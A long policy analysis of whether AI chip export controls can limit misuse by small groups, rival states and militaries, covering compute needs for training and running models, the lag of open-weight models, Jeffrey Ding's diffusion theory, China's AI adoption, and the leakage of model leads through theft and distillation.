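Anthropic's Dario Amodei worries that if the many malicious but otherwise average people all get an easy way to kill millions, "sooner or later one of them will do it". Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* contrasts this with the view of David Manheim, who runs a non-profit concerned with long-term risks. He thinks people should start by asking why there is so little terrorism. Most people don't want to do it, and those who do rarely have the expertise and resources to make a deadly biological weapon.

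The disagreement matters because the answer determines how effective a control has to be. Suppose each group with the capability has a 1% chance of carrying out an attack in a given year, and a control keeps the capability from nine groups in ten. If 1,000 groups would otherwise have it, the control reduces the chance of at least one attack that year from nearly 100% to 63%. If only five would, the control reduces that chance from 4.9% to 0.5%.

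If there are many dangerous groups, even a control that stops 90% of them leaves an attack more likely than not within the year, whereas if there are few, an imperfect control removes most of the risk. The history of terrorism suggests that few people now have both the motive and the skill. But AI might increase their number by making skill less necessary, as Amodei fears.

One group's cyberattacks are usually not enough to cause a catastrophe. Criminal gangs attack companies every day, and each attack does limited damage. A policy that stops only half of these attacks is therefore still worth having.

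Requiring a control to stop everyone forever is too strict as a general rule. That standard fits biological weapons best, because a single success could be disastrous. A chip control that some groups evade could still be useful if it made dangerous capabilities much harder for most small groups to get, which depends on how many chips they need.

### The chips needed to train a model

A group could train its own model. Epoch AI publishes estimates of the training compute of leading models, including some with open weights. An H100 running at 30% of its peak speed performs about 9 × 10^21 operations a year. Dividing a model's training compute by a quarter of that figure gives the number of H100s needed to train it in three months.

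| Model | Training compute (FLOP) | H100s for a three-month run |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, August 2025 (speculative estimate) | 6.6 × 10^25 | 28,000 |
| Kimi K2.5, January 2026 | 5.8 × 10^24 | 2,500 |
| ESM3, a protein model, 2024 | about 10^24 | 430 |
| A model at the 2023 US reporting threshold for biological data | 10^23 | 43 |

Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot, scored 148 on Epoch AI's index of general capability. Less than six months earlier, GPT-5 had scored 150 with perhaps eleven times the compute.

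Even so, running 2,500 H100s would be a large undertaking for a small group. The chips draw about three megawatts before cooling. At an assumed rental price of $2 per chip-hour, the final run alone would cost about $11 million. The group would also need engineers who have trained such models before and money for failed attempts. If it had to train its own chatbot, chip controls would be a serious obstacle today, but a smaller one each year. If algorithmic efficiency triples each year, training a model like Kimi K2.5 would take only about 90 H100s after three years.

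Models trained on protein or DNA sequences already need much less computing power than the largest chatbots. EvolutionaryScale reported using about 10^24 FLOP to train ESM3, less than a fiftieth of the estimate for GPT-5. Hindustan Times notes that a relatively small model can be very capable in biology if its developers have good specialised data. A chip limit based on the needs of the largest chatbots would miss such models. However, these models are mostly tools for people who already know some biology, so they do less than a chatbot to turn a novice into a threat.

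### The chips needed to run one

Somebody who runs a finished model has no training bill. The main requirement is enough memory to hold the weights:

memory = number of weights × bytes per weight.

A model with a trillion weights, stored at 8 bits (one byte) each, takes up about 1,000 gigabytes. Nvidia's H200 chip has 141 gigabytes of memory, so a standard server with eight of them has 1,128, enough to hold the model and leave about 130 gigabytes for the text it is working on. Storing each weight in 4 bits halves the memory needed, so the model fits on four H200s, but its answers get somewhat worse. An eight-chip server costs several hundred thousand dollars, and a group could also rent one by the hour.

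In August 2025, Epoch AI found that a single gaming GPU costing under $2,500 could run small models that matched the world's best from 6 to 12 months earlier. For example, LG's EXAONE 4.0, a model with 32 billion weights released in July 2025, scored 74% on a test of very difficult science questions. OpenAI's o1, one of the best models of December 2024, had scored 75%. Epoch AI warns that developers are more likely to tune small models for particular tests, so the lag in real use may be somewhat longer.

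A small group also doesn't need many answers. In the trial by Hong and colleagues, the people with AI sent an average of 23 prompts a day. If each answer took 2,000 tokens (the word fragments that a model reads and writes) and the server produced 1,000 tokens a second, it could answer one person's prompts for the day in less than a minute. So a limit on chips would have to be extremely strict to stop anyone from asking a model for advice.

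### How long until a capability is downloadable

How long a small group must wait to download a model with a given capability depends mostly on how far open-weight models trail closed ones, whose developers keep the weights private. Several organisations have measured this lag.

Epoch AI found that open models lagged closed ones by an average of three months in October 2025, and by about four months in the first part of 2026. AISI tested models' hacking skills on 70 short tasks, from ones a technically minded novice could solve to ones that normally take an expert. It also tested them on attacks against simulated networks, including a 32-step attack on a company that would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2, released by the Chinese company Z.ai in June 2026, did about as well on the short tasks as closed models from four months earlier. On the simulated networks, it did about as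 well as a closed model from nearly seven months earlier.

The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested the same model. According to its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), GLM-5.2's general abilities were similar to those of GPT-5.2, released in December 2025, and its hacking abilities were similar to those of Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026.

| What was measured | Date | Lag behind closed models | Source |
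|---|---|---|---|
| General capability | October 2025 | 3 months | Epoch AI |
| General capability | May 2026 | 4 months | Epoch AI |
| General capability, GLM-5.2 | July 2026 | about 6 months | CAISI |
| Hacking skills | most of 2025 | 6 to 10 months | AISI |
| Hacking skills | July 2026 | 4 to 7 months | AISI |
| Hacking skills, GLM-5.3 | October 2026 | 6 to 7 months | Epoch AI |

Researchers used different tests, so the table doesn't show whether the lag in hacking skills shrank and then grew again. AISI thinks it slightly underestimated the open-weight models because it made no special effort to get the most out of them. But developers can tune their models for public tests, which makes a lag look shorter than it is. AISI also warns that its result doesn't predict whether open-weight models will match the large jumps in hacking ability that two closed models made in April 2026.

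GLM-5.2 was some way from being able to break into a company on its own. In the 32-step attack on an undefended simulated network, it kept pace with Opus 4.6 until step 11 and then stalled. But that limit is temporary if open-weight models keep trailing closed ones by several months. Even if the lag were twice as long as these figures suggest, anyone could download a model with a dangerous capability within about a year of that capability first appearing.

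### Hosted and stolen models

A group that uses a company's chatbot over the internet needs no AI chips of its own, because the company supplies them. According to *The Price of Progress* (2025), the cost of using a model to get a given score on tests of knowledge, reasoning, mathematics or programming has fallen by a factor of roughly 5 to 10 a year. AISI paid about $85 for a long simulated cyberattack with a leading closed model, so at that rate the same attempt might cost $8.50 to $17 in a year.

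The public's protection here comes from the company's control over its own service. The company can monitor requests, refuse some, ban customers and withdraw a model that turns out to be dangerous. A criminal might get around some of these measures, but the company can respond when it notices, and it can help the police.

A thief who copies the weights of a closed model escapes that control and then needs the same hardware as someone running an open-weight model. Running a stolen model with five trillion weights would take about five H200 servers. That is more than most small groups would have available, but far too few chips for a government to notice, so the useful defence is to prevent the theft.

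### Chips and uranium

Hendrycks and colleagues want to control chips like enriched uranium. Terrorists can't build a nuclear bomb without highly enriched uranium or plutonium, and making either takes roughly a state's resources, so small groups can't get the material if governments guard their stocks. Training a frontier model similarly takes industrial quantities of hardware that a small group can't assemble in secret.

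The similarity ends once the model is trained. Two bombs need twice as much uranium as one, but a second copy of a model costs almost nothing, and whoever receives it doesn't need the thousands of chips that trained it. In this respect a training cluster is closer to an enrichment plant than to uranium. Even that comparison makes chip controls look more effective than they are, because a trained model, unlike enriched uranium, can be put on the internet for anyone to download.

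Unlike the compute needed to train an AI model to a given capability, the uranium needed for a bomb does not shrink each year. The International Atomic Energy Agency treats 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium as roughly the amount from which somebody could make a bomb. If that amount fell by two-thirds every year, it would be about 100 grams after five years, and inspectors would have a much harder job.

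Finally, AI chips have many ordinary uses, which Sastry and colleagues concede is a weakness in the analogy. Keeping eight H200s from every malicious group would require licensing and inspecting a large part of the computer industry. Gamers also own millions of weaker chips that can run a useful model, and controlling those would mean regulating computers in people's homes.

The analogy is therefore a decent guide to who can train the next frontier model, but a poor guide to who can use the previous one.

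### What chip controls can still do

The best argument for chip controls is that they delay the spread of dangerous capabilities to small groups. The strongest open-weight models of 2026 came mostly from Chinese developers such as Z.ai, DeepSeek and Moonshot. A control that slows those companies also delays when a small group anywhere can download a given capability, even if officials wrote it with the Chinese army in mind.

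The delay seems modest. The model in the previous section gave a lead of about ten months, assuming growing budgets and a 10 to 1 advantage in compute, and most measured lags are shorter. Distillation and published research probably explain part of the difference. American companies, including OpenAI and Google DeepMind, also publish weights. If Chinese developers fell far behind, small groups would download an American model instead, unless American companies had stopped releasing weights.

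A delay of a few months can still be valuable if people use it to prepare. Pilz and colleagues argue that the success of protective measures depends on how much time passes between a large developer discovering a harmful capability and malicious or careless people getting it. They want governments to set up ways for large developers to share what they find, and to require those developers to assess the risks of a capability spreading. Six months is enough to repair a lot of software, but it is probably too short to develop a vaccine and give it to everybody.

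The case for chip controls is stronger against small hostile states. A pariah government might want to train its own model, free of foreign safeguards, or run thousands of copies of someone else's. Either would take a great many chips, a suitable building and a reliable power supply. Smugglers can move eight chips in a car, but moving 2,500 takes a network of shell companies and dealers, which leaves traces. Smuggling on that scale is still possible. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) describes chip smuggling as reportedly widespread and apparently growing.

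Controls on large clusters also limit the scale of automated hacking. AISI allowed up to 100 million tokens for each attempt at its simulated attacks. At 1,000 tokens a second, a server would take over a day to use that many. A gang that wanted to run a thousand such attacks at once would need about a thousand servers, a cluster that a government could hope to find or deny. This helps only against attacks that grow with the number of model copies, and does little against the person who asks 23 questions a day.

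### Measures that fit misuse better

Limits on releasing weights act at the moment when a capability spreads, after which nobody can recall it. A government could require tests for dangerous biological and cyber abilities before release, and forbid the release of models that fail. This would give up the benefits of open-weight release for those models, which AISI says include private hosting, adaptation to special tasks, independence from a provider's changes and some kinds of safety research. A national rule would also leave foreign developers free to publish, and many of the best open-weight models are Chinese. According to The Next Web, the White House's voluntary review of frontier models for cyber risk doesn't cover open models.

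Governments can ask who uses the models that companies host, and for what. Chatham House proposes checks on who uses frontier systems through the cloud, and limits on what queries they may run and at what scale. It would combine these with limits on training compute, on the theory that three barriers are much harder to get around than one.

Screening orders for custom DNA, which researchers usually buy from specialised companies, can also reduce the risk of biological weapons without controlling AI. The company compares each order with known dangerous sequences, checks the customer, and refuses or delays anything suspicious. ChinaTalk's *How the US and China Can Cooperate on AI Biorisk* calls these companies one of the few chokepoints between knowing how to make a pathogen and having one. A small group that needs custom DNA has to get past this check however good its AI model is and however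 cheap compute becomes.

Screening has unusually broad support. An open letter of June 2026, presented in GEN's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026), calls for a legal requirement. The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind are among its signatories, according to The Decoder's *AI can now coach amateur virologists*. Gammack, who runs the DNA manufacturer Ansa Biotechnologies, has also argued against relying on an honour system. A Senate bill introduced in January would direct the Commerce Department to require companies to screen their orders and customers, according to Mondaq's *Senate Bill Would Establish Federal Biotechnology Security Framework*.

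The US government has moved in the same direction. Under a federal standard that took effect on 13 October 2026, it asks companies to catch sequences that are dangerous because of what they do, even if they don't resemble anything on an official list. That change matters more as AI gets better at designing new sequences. But eleven days before the standard took effect, Ram (2026) pointed out in *New DNA Screening Standard Has No Clear Playbook* that the government still hadn't issued its promised guidance on how to do this. In November, Homeland Security News Wire listed a *Science* report on new US rules for ordering synthetic DNA, which had drawn "tempered praise" from biosecurity experts.

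As with any control on small groups, one careless supplier can undermine screening by all the others. China has about 34% of the world's DNA synthesis companies, and American rules don't bind them. ChinaTalk proposes putting screening on the agenda of the US–China talks on AI. The burden would fall mainly on DNA companies, and neither government has a strong reason to refuse.

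## Does national power come from inventing the best AI or from using it widely?

Chip controls have a better chance against a rival state than against small groups, because a state that wants to use AI everywhere needs chips in quantities that officials can count. But the government imposing them must decide what kind of lead it wants. Sullivan's 2022 speech was about staying ahead in the best technology. Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, thinks this matters less than most people in Washington assume. He argues that countries have become leading powers mainly by using new technologies more widely than their rivals.

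### Ding's theory and its three cases

Ding studies general-purpose technologies, which many industries can use, which keep improving for decades, and which lead people to invent other things around them. Electricity and computers are the standard examples.

The usual account of how such technologies make countries powerful is the leading-sector theory, as Ding calls it in an interview with the Brussels think tank ECIPE (2025). In this account, one country gets ahead in a fast-growing new industry and sells to everyone else at a large profit while its rivals can't yet make the product. The profits pay for armies and for the next new industry. The lead has to come early because rivals eventually learn to make the product.

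Ding thinks that most of the gains come later and in other industries. In an interview with China Leadership Monitor, he says it is difficult for one nation to corner all the innovations in a foundational technology. Rivals can't copy as quickly the work of fitting the technology into thousands of firms. A factory gained little from just replacing its steam engine with an electric motor. The owner also had to rearrange the machines, retrain the workers and often put up a new building. Edison opened his first power station in New York in 1882, but American factories didn't see most of the productivity gain until the 1920s.

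On this theory, the country whose firms do this work soonest and in the most industries gains the most. It needs many competent engineers more than it needs a few brilliant ones, so Ding pays close attention to education and training.

He tests the theory on three periods in his book *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers*. Good Authority's *Who will win the AI race?* (2025) reports that the book has attracted attention from Microsoft and former British prime minister Rishi Sunak.

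The leading-sector theory attributes Britain's rise during the first industrial revolution to cotton textiles, while Ding attributes it to the spread of iron machinery through many industries. France had excellent scientists and elite engineering schools, but Britain had more mechanics who could build a machine, adapt it to a particular workshop and repair it.

In the decades before the First World War, Germany dominated synthetic dyes and much of the chemical industry, and the best American students went there to learn. Ding says in an interview with Johanna Costigan that a ranking of countries by Nobel Prizes would have underestimated the United States. Yet the United States became the leading economic power. American firms used machine tools and interchangeable parts to make goods from sewing machines to cars, and American colleges trained many ordinary mechanical engineers.

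In the 1980s, Japan took much of the world market for memory chips and consumer electronics, but its economy did not overtake that of the United States, though many Americans expected it to. American firms put computers to wider use, in shops and banks as well as factories, and the United States had a broader base of people who could program them.

Three cases are not many, and each has other explanations. The United States had a larger population and home market than Germany, and Japan had a financial crash around 1990 that had little to do with computers. The Japanese case is still hard to explain with the leading-sector theory, because Japan led in the fashionable industries and the expected change of leadership never came.

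### China's "diffusion deficit"

Political scientists often call the spread of a technology's use diffusion. In *The diffusion deficit in scientific and technological power*, Ding (2024) argues that assessments of China's rise give diffusion too little weight. A country has a diffusion deficit if it is much better at inventing technologies than at adopting them. In the Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Explaining China's Diffusion Deficit* (2024), Ding compares China today with the Soviet Union of the 1960s, whose scientific achievements misled many observers about its economy.

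In written testimony to the Senate intelligence committee, *National security and economic competitiveness implications of AI*, Ding (2023) used the 2020 Global Innovation Index, which ranks countries on dozens of indicators. He separated the indicators of invention, such as the quality of a country's top three universities, from those of adoption, such as the links between its universities and businesses. China's average rank was 13.8 for invention and 47.2 for adoption, while the United States averaged 11.9 and 26.9. China was therefore about two places behind the United States on invention and about 20 places behind on adoption.

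His other evidence shows a similar gap. China ranked 83rd on an index of access to and use of information technology, 67 places below the United States. In 2018, American firms' average cloud computing adoption rate was over 85%, more than double the Chinese rate. In 2020–21, the United States had 159 universities with at least one researcher who had published at a leading AI conference, while China had 29.

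Ding blames the remains of central planning. He tells Costigan that much Chinese research happens in government institutes, that Chinese universities have weak links with companies, and that American law makes it easier to turn university research into a start-up.

Nearly all these numbers describe China before ChatGPT came out in November 2022, and Ding chose which indicators belonged in which group. Rankings like these also mostly measure how intensively a country uses technology, not how much it uses in total. A country of 1.4 billion people with a mediocre adoption rate might still run more AI than any country except the United States. Ding himself says China adopted mobile payments and high-speed rail very successfully.

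The gap between Chinese and American models has also shrunk since Ding testified in 2023. He quoted an article he had co-written, which put Chinese language models years behind their international competitors. By 2026, the best Chinese open-weight models were roughly four to seven months behind. This change fits his view that one country can hardly keep a foundational technology to itself.

### Why AI might be different

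In *The AI Balance of Power*, Adam Segal of the Council on Foreign Relations describes the possibility that worries Ding's critics most. If developers can use advanced models to build better ones, he says, AI systems could improve themselves rapidly, and the gap between the leading AI powers and everyone else could grow so wide that middle powers never catch up. Engineers did not use dynamos to invent better dynamos in this way. If AI does work like this, being first would matter a great deal, and a rival whose firms had carefully adopted last year's models would have wasted its effort. Segal does not claim that this will happen, and he notes that other researchers are sceptical about superintelligence.

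AI might also spread without the long reorganisation that electricity required. Firms get it as software, often by subscription, and can start using it the same day. A good enough system might do the engineering work needed to install it. That would undermine the core of Ding's theory, because a country short of engineers could make up the shortage with chips to run AI.

The best reply is that much of the delay has nothing to do with engineering. An insurer that wants AI to handle claims has to give the system access to its records, decide who is responsible for mistakes, satisfy its regulator and change the jobs of its claims staff. Better models make some of this easier, but they seem unlikely to make all of it quick.

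Ding told the senators that his argument applies mainly to economic competition and has less bearing on prestige, control of global supply chains and military power, where it may be right to concentrate on invention. But he added that an army can be the first to field an advanced system and still be slow to adopt it throughout its units. In the interview with Costigan, he goes further and predicts, from the history of military electrification, that AI's largest effects on military power will take decades. He also calls the Biden administration "overly preoccupied" with its lead in innovation. Someone who accepts his economic argument could reasonably reject the military prediction, because it depends heavily on one historical analogy.

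### How widely firms use AI

The best American evidence on how many firms use AI comes from an official survey that questions a representative sample every two weeks. From December 2025 to May 2026, between 17% and 20% of firms said they had used AI in the previous two weeks, according to the U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026). The rate was about 40% in the information sector and about 14% in retail. Use grew among firms with at least 20 employees but did not change significantly among smaller ones.

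The trend in adoption is harder to read than the level because the Bureau changed its question in November 2025. It used to ask about AI used "in producing goods or services" and now asks about AI used in "any business function". A Federal Reserve note (2026) reports that adoption rose by 3.9 percentage points, or 68%, in the year before the change, which implies a rate of just under 10% by then. The rate under the new question was about 18% by the end of 2025, and much of that jump must come from the wording.

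Most firms that use AI don't use it for much. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a Census Bureau working paper, finds that firms using AI employ 32% of workers, though not all of those workers necessarily use it. Of these firms, 57% use AI in three or fewer business functions, according to the National Bureau of Economic Research's summary of the paper. Three years after ChatGPT's release, AI was spreading quickly compared with electricity, but few firms seemed to have reorganised around it.

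China has made AI adoption an official goal. In August 2025 its cabinet, the State Council, published *Opinions on Deepening the Implementation of the "Artificial Intelligence+" Initiative*, usually known as the "AI Plus" plan. It covers science, industry, consumption, welfare, government and international cooperation. It calls for AI education at every academic level, cheap shared computing power open to all, and pilot bases where firms can try out applications. Much of this is what someone who agreed with Ding would recommend for a country with a diffusion deficit.

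The plan's main target is a "penetration rate" of over 70% by 2027 and over 90% by 2030 for "new generation smart terminal devices and intelligent agents". MERICS, a German research institute that studies China, calls the plan's targets lofty, but they are also vague. The devices include AI-equipped phones, computers and cars, so China might get much of the way to 90% just because people replace their old phones.

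Progress reports have the same problem. China's planning agency says that AI has reached over 80% of the country's "key industries", according to Xinhua's *China's AI evolving fast from pilot to application* (2026), but the article doesn't explain which industries are key or what counts as reaching one. The industry ministry gives a more useful figure, saying that over 30% of manufacturers "above the designated size" have adopted AI, according to Global Times' *China's core AI industry exceeds 1.2 trillion yuan* (2026). The phrase normally refers to firms with a yearly revenue of at least 20 million yuan, about $3 million.

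| Country | What officials counted | Share | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | All firms, AI used in the past two weeks, to May 2026 | 17–20% | U.S. Census Bureau |
| United States | Firms with 100 to 249 employees, to May 2026 | 32% | U.S. Census Bureau |
| United States | Firms with at least 250 employees | 37% | U.S. Census Bureau |
| China | Larger manufacturers that have adopted AI, 2026 | over 30% | Global Times |
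| China | "Penetration" of "key industries", 2026 | over 80% | Xinhua |

Only the figures for medium-sized and large firms are even roughly comparable, and they are close together. But the American figure covers only firms that had used AI within the past two weeks, while the Chinese ministry's may include firms that once ran a trial. The table therefore doesn't show that either country is ahead, though it gives little support to the idea that China is still as far behind as it was with cloud computing in 2018.

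Some of China's newer targets will be easier to check. According to ChinaTechNews' *National 'AI Plus Software' Blueprint Promoted as China's State Council Accelerates Integration* (2026), a plan from October aims to have AI development platforms in over 20,000 large software companies by 2028. Even Global Times, a state newspaper that rarely emphasizes bad news, lists high costs and fragmented applications as obstacles to large-scale adoption.

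### What this means for chips

If Ding is right about AI, a lead of a few months in the best model matters much less than it seems to. Adoption takes years or decades, and a six-month-old model would serve most firms well. The number of chips available to ordinary firms matters more, because every use of AI takes compute to run the model.

How many chips a country needs depends on what people do with AI. Suppose 100 million office workers each ask a chatbot 23 questions a day, the average in the trial by Hong and colleagues, and each answer takes 2,000 tokens. A server with eight H200 chips that produces 1,000 tokens a second, day and night, could serve nearly 1,900 of these workers, so the whole workforce would need about 430,000 chips. If each worker instead had an AI agent (a program that carries out long tasks by itself) that used a million tokens a day, the workforce would need about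 9.3 million chips.

Estimates of Huawei's output for 2025 ranged from 200,000 to 800,000 chips, all weaker than an H200. At that rate, China could make enough chips to run the chatbots within a few years, but making enough for the agents would take well over a decade. Since the AI Plus plan is largely about agents, a limit on the number of chips could plausibly hold it back, but the effect would weaken over time as better models and software get more out of each chip.

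A limit on chip quality does much less to slow adoption. Apart from the electricity bill, it makes no difference to an insurer whether its claims software runs on this year's chips or on twice as many older ones. The second Trump administration's policy of selling China chips about 18 months behind the best may preserve an American lead in training new models, but if Ding is right, what matters is how many of those chips China gets.

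The theory that power comes from using AI widely can support either strict limits on chip sales to China or more sales. If wide use takes millions of chips, the theory implies that the United States should sell China as few as possible, including old ones. Supporters of selling more say Chinese firms will adopt AI whatever Washington does, so the only choice is whether they do it on American chips. If they do, American companies earn the money and Chinese programmers keep writing software for American hardware.

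Supporters of strict limits differ from supporters of freer sales in believing that refusing to sell chips to China would slow AI adoption there.

Refusing to sell chips to China might not reduce its supply much, because Chinese manufacturers could replace the missing chips. Suppose China wants to buy a million American chips and the US refuses. If Chinese factories made up 90% of the order, China would end up with 100,000 fewer chips and American companies would lose a million sales. If they could replace only 20%, China would have 800,000 fewer. If those factories already sell everything they can make, they can replace very little in the same year. Over five or ten years they could replace a lot more, partly because refused orders would bring them customers and money.

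But selling chips to China may not stop it from becoming self-reliant either. MERICS thinks looser American controls could even help China learn to design and produce its own chips, and it expects Beijing to support its chip industry heavily even if China can buy powerful American chips. If Beijing will fund its own factories anyway, selling chips adds to China's stock now and does little to keep it dependent later.

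The premise could also be false if something other than chips holds Chinese firms back, which is closer to Ding's own view. If a firm has nobody who can fit AI into its work, having more or fewer chips makes no difference. Ding recommended to the Senate that the United States stop exaggerating China's abilities, revive an office that used to advise Congress on technology, and spend more on community colleges and on helping small businesses use AI. He didn't recommend any chip controls.

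On the evidence so far, volume limits would probably slow China's adoption of AI for a few years if agents become common, but would do little if most firms keep using AI as they do now. The case for strict limits is therefore stronger than the case for free sales to China, but it depends on wider use of agents, which are still rare.

### Selling to everyone else

Sales to third countries raise a different issue, because few Americans would object if Brazil or India used AI more. In July 2025 President Trump ordered the Commerce Department to promote exports of complete American AI packages, including chips, cloud services and models. Supporters of such exports want other countries to build on American systems before they settle on Chinese ones.

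China is competing for the same customers. The AI Plus plan describes AI as "an international public good" and promises open-source technology and help for poorer countries to build their AI capabilities. A country can also run a free Chinese model on American chips, so sales of Nvidia chips are a weak measure of whose AI it uses.

Ding's theory supports exporting American AI less than one might expect. Ding argues that power comes from adoption in a country's own economy, so when an Indian bank adopts American AI, most of the benefit goes to India. The idea that a country gains power by dominating the world market for a new product is much closer to the leading-sector theory, which Ding rejects.

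Justifying the exports on grounds of national power also requires assuming that customers will find it hard to leave and that the seller can use this against them. Segal thinks AI companies could cut weaker states off from data, compute or models in a dispute over taxes or regulation. This is supply chain control, one of the areas where Ding says his argument applies less.

If American chipmakers can't make enough chips for everyone, exports also leave American firms with fewer chips. The argument for exports is strongest if chips are plentiful or foreign buyers would otherwise buy from a Chinese supplier.

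The power to cut customers off also gives them a reason to avoid American systems. Segal describes the European Union, the Gulf states, India, Japan and South Korea as trying to depend less on both Washington and Beijing, and hoping that adoption will matter at least as much as invention. He also warns that foreign partners may come to mistrust American technology if Washington politicises its relations with AI companies. He cites the Pentagon's decision to label Anthropic a supply chain risk after the two fell out over surveillance and autonomous weapons. A foreign government might reasonably wonder whether a similar dispute would affect its own service.

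## Does military advantage depend on training models or on running them?

Ding told the Senate that armed forces may be right to concentrate on invention, which in AI would mean having the best model. But a rival can reproduce much of what a good model does within months, while its chips limit how many copies it can run. For military work in data centres, having more total compute is probably the longer-lasting advantage. The main doubt is whether an army needs so many chips that its country's total would limit it.

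### What each military use needs

An armed force that wants to train a better model needs thousands of fast chips with very fast connections, because the chips constantly exchange partial results. ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead* counts only clusters of more than 2,000 chips as useful for training frontier models. Weaker chips can do the job, but more of them are needed. According to RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025), matching a cluster of 100,000 Nvidia B200s might take 300,000 of Huawei's Ascend 910C chips, with more electricity and harder engineering. American controls affect training most directly, because the 2022 rules limited both a chip's arithmetic speed and the speed of its connections.

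Once a model is trained, a military could run many copies of it to read intercepted messages, compare thousands of ways to supply a force, and search for flaws in foreign networks. Each copy needs one or a few servers, and the copies can run in different cities. The chip reads the model's weights again for every token it produces, so fast memory often matters more than fast arithmetic. Chips usually use high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which manufacturers stack next to the processor.

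Data-centre controls do affect China's ability to run models, but they came late. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* says Nvidia's H20 has about 15% of the H200's arithmetic speed but is arguably better than an H100 at running models. Chinese buyers legally acquired about 1.5 million H20s before April 2025. The United States restricted exports of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) itself in December 2024, but news of the plan had come out in July. RAND's *DeepSeek's Lesson* (2025) says Chinese firms probably used those months to stockpile enough HBM to last a while.

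Weapons need much less computing power. If jamming cuts a drone's radio link, the drone must recognise its target with its own computer to keep following it. That computer runs on a battery and typically has a small fraction of an H100's speed. Companies sell similar chips for cameras, cars and robots, and limits on data-centre chips mostly don't cover them.

Controls on chip manufacturing affect phone chips as well as AI chips. The November 2026 rule also ended one way for chip factories to certify for themselves that an advanced chip for a Chinese designer needed no licence. ChinaTalk cites a Financial Times report that TSMC and Samsung then began pausing shipments to Chinese customers, including phone makers. ChinaTalk expects officials to approve most phone chips eventually.

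### Heim's case for counting chips

Lennart Heim, who also co-wrote Sastry et al. and Pilz et al., argued in an April 2025 RAND commentary that Chinese models would probably match American ones that year, and that this would matter less than people feared. He compares chips to factory equipment. A manufacturer with few production lines can still make an excellent product, but not many of them. Similarly, a country short of chips can reserve enough for one big training run. Even American companies spend only a fraction of their compute on training frontier models.

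The shortage affects everything else. Fewer companies can work at the frontier, researchers run fewer experiments, and the models serve fewer people. Heim compares AI systems to remote employees, so a country with ten times the compute can employ about ten times as many. In ChinaTalk's *AI Geopolitics in the Age of Test-Time Compute*, he adds that the shortage reinforces itself, because a company with fewer users earns less and has less to spend on chips for its next model.

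Heim's forecast was roughly right. Chinese models got close but did not catch up, and in October 2026 the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, put them about six and a half months behind. But he writes mainly about the economy, and his argument applies to armed forces only if they have useful work for very large numbers of AI agents.

Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, gives another reason to care about the chips that run models, first in Forethought's *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) and then in a later version, *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* (Ord 2025). Until about 2024, developers improved models mostly by making them bigger. Then they found that a model also does better if it produces a long chain of reasoning before it answers, which takes more compute for every answer.

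Suppose, as Ord does, that developers make a model more capable by using 100 times as much compute per task. The same chips can then do only a hundredth as many tasks. Dario Amodei has estimated that the chips used to train a frontier model could run millions of copies of it. Under Ord's assumption, those chips would do the work of only tens of thousands of copies.

This makes theft less rewarding. A thief who copies the weights still has to pay to run the model, and that would now be most of the cost. Open-weight models become less important for the same reason. Ord makes an exception for people who need only a few answers, such as someone seeking help with a chemical weapon. They can run a weaker model for a long time on each answer, so his argument implies that stolen or open-weight models could still be dangerous in the hands of terrorists, even if they would be less useful to armies.

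The argument depends on how developers use the extra compute. If they use it internally to produce training data for the next model, Ord thinks the consequences are much less clear and might include faster progress. His main scenario also assumes that trained models stay near the level of GPT-5 or improve slowly. This assumption looks too pessimistic after the jumps in hacking ability in April 2026, although longer thinking may explain part of those jumps.

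### How a lead in models leaks

In the ChinaTalk interview, Heim says a trained model is just a file of a few gigabytes or terabytes, which a thief can copy. Methods leak too. Heim calls new ideas "compute multipliers" because anyone who learns a more efficient method gets more out of the chips they already have. He complained that the leading American companies, despite their secrecy, were still easy to hack, and that anyone at the right parties in San Francisco could pick up their ideas.

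Distillation doesn't even require a break-in, since a company can pose as an ordinary customer to collect a stronger model's answers.

ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* (December 2026) describes Chinese companies as "drafting" behind American ones, as a cyclist rides behind another to avoid the wind. Chinese companies can also buy the same specialised training data as American ones, later and for less. ChinaTalk estimates that China is six to seven months behind the US and would be 13 to 14 months behind if its companies could not follow American ones.

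The Institute for Progress got nearly the same result. *United States vs China* (Heffernan, 2026) reports that the institute calculated a lead of about 13 months from a 16 to 1 American advantage in training compute, and that distillation closes roughly half of that lead. The 13 months is plausible. If training budgets grow fivefold a year and algorithms improve threefold, the formula ln(ratio)/ln(g), with g = 5 × 3 = 15, gives about 12 months for a ratio of 16.

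How much distillation contributed is less certain. If researchers estimate its effect by comparing an expected gap with an observed one, the difference also includes the effects of everything they left out. In *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026) list smuggled chips, espionage and returning researchers among the other American sources of Chinese capability. Chinese researchers may also be better than the calculation assumes.

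In 2026, American companies loudly blamed distillation for helping Chinese laboratories keep up. Anthropic wrote that these laboratories had stayed close only through talent, loopholes in the export controls and "large-scale distillation attacks". Anthropic competes with them and wants tight controls, so it has an interest in this explanation, but it can also see what its customers ask its models, which outsiders can't. The US government accused Chinese developers of distilling aggressively and maliciously, and Beijing rejected the accusation, according to ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака*. Moonshot, which makes the Kimi models, faced accusations of distillation and of training on restricted American chips in countries such as Thailand. China's embassy called the accusations entirely unfounded, Heffernan reports.

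American companies are now trying to stop distillation. In *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, Ahmed (2026) wrote in late November that this crackdown and the export controls could widen the gap between American and Chinese models to as much as nine months. If the gap grows towards 13 months while the ratio of American to Chinese compute stays about the same, distillation was probably a large part of what had kept it small. If the gap stays at six or seven months, either the defences are failing or distillation mattered less than American companies say.

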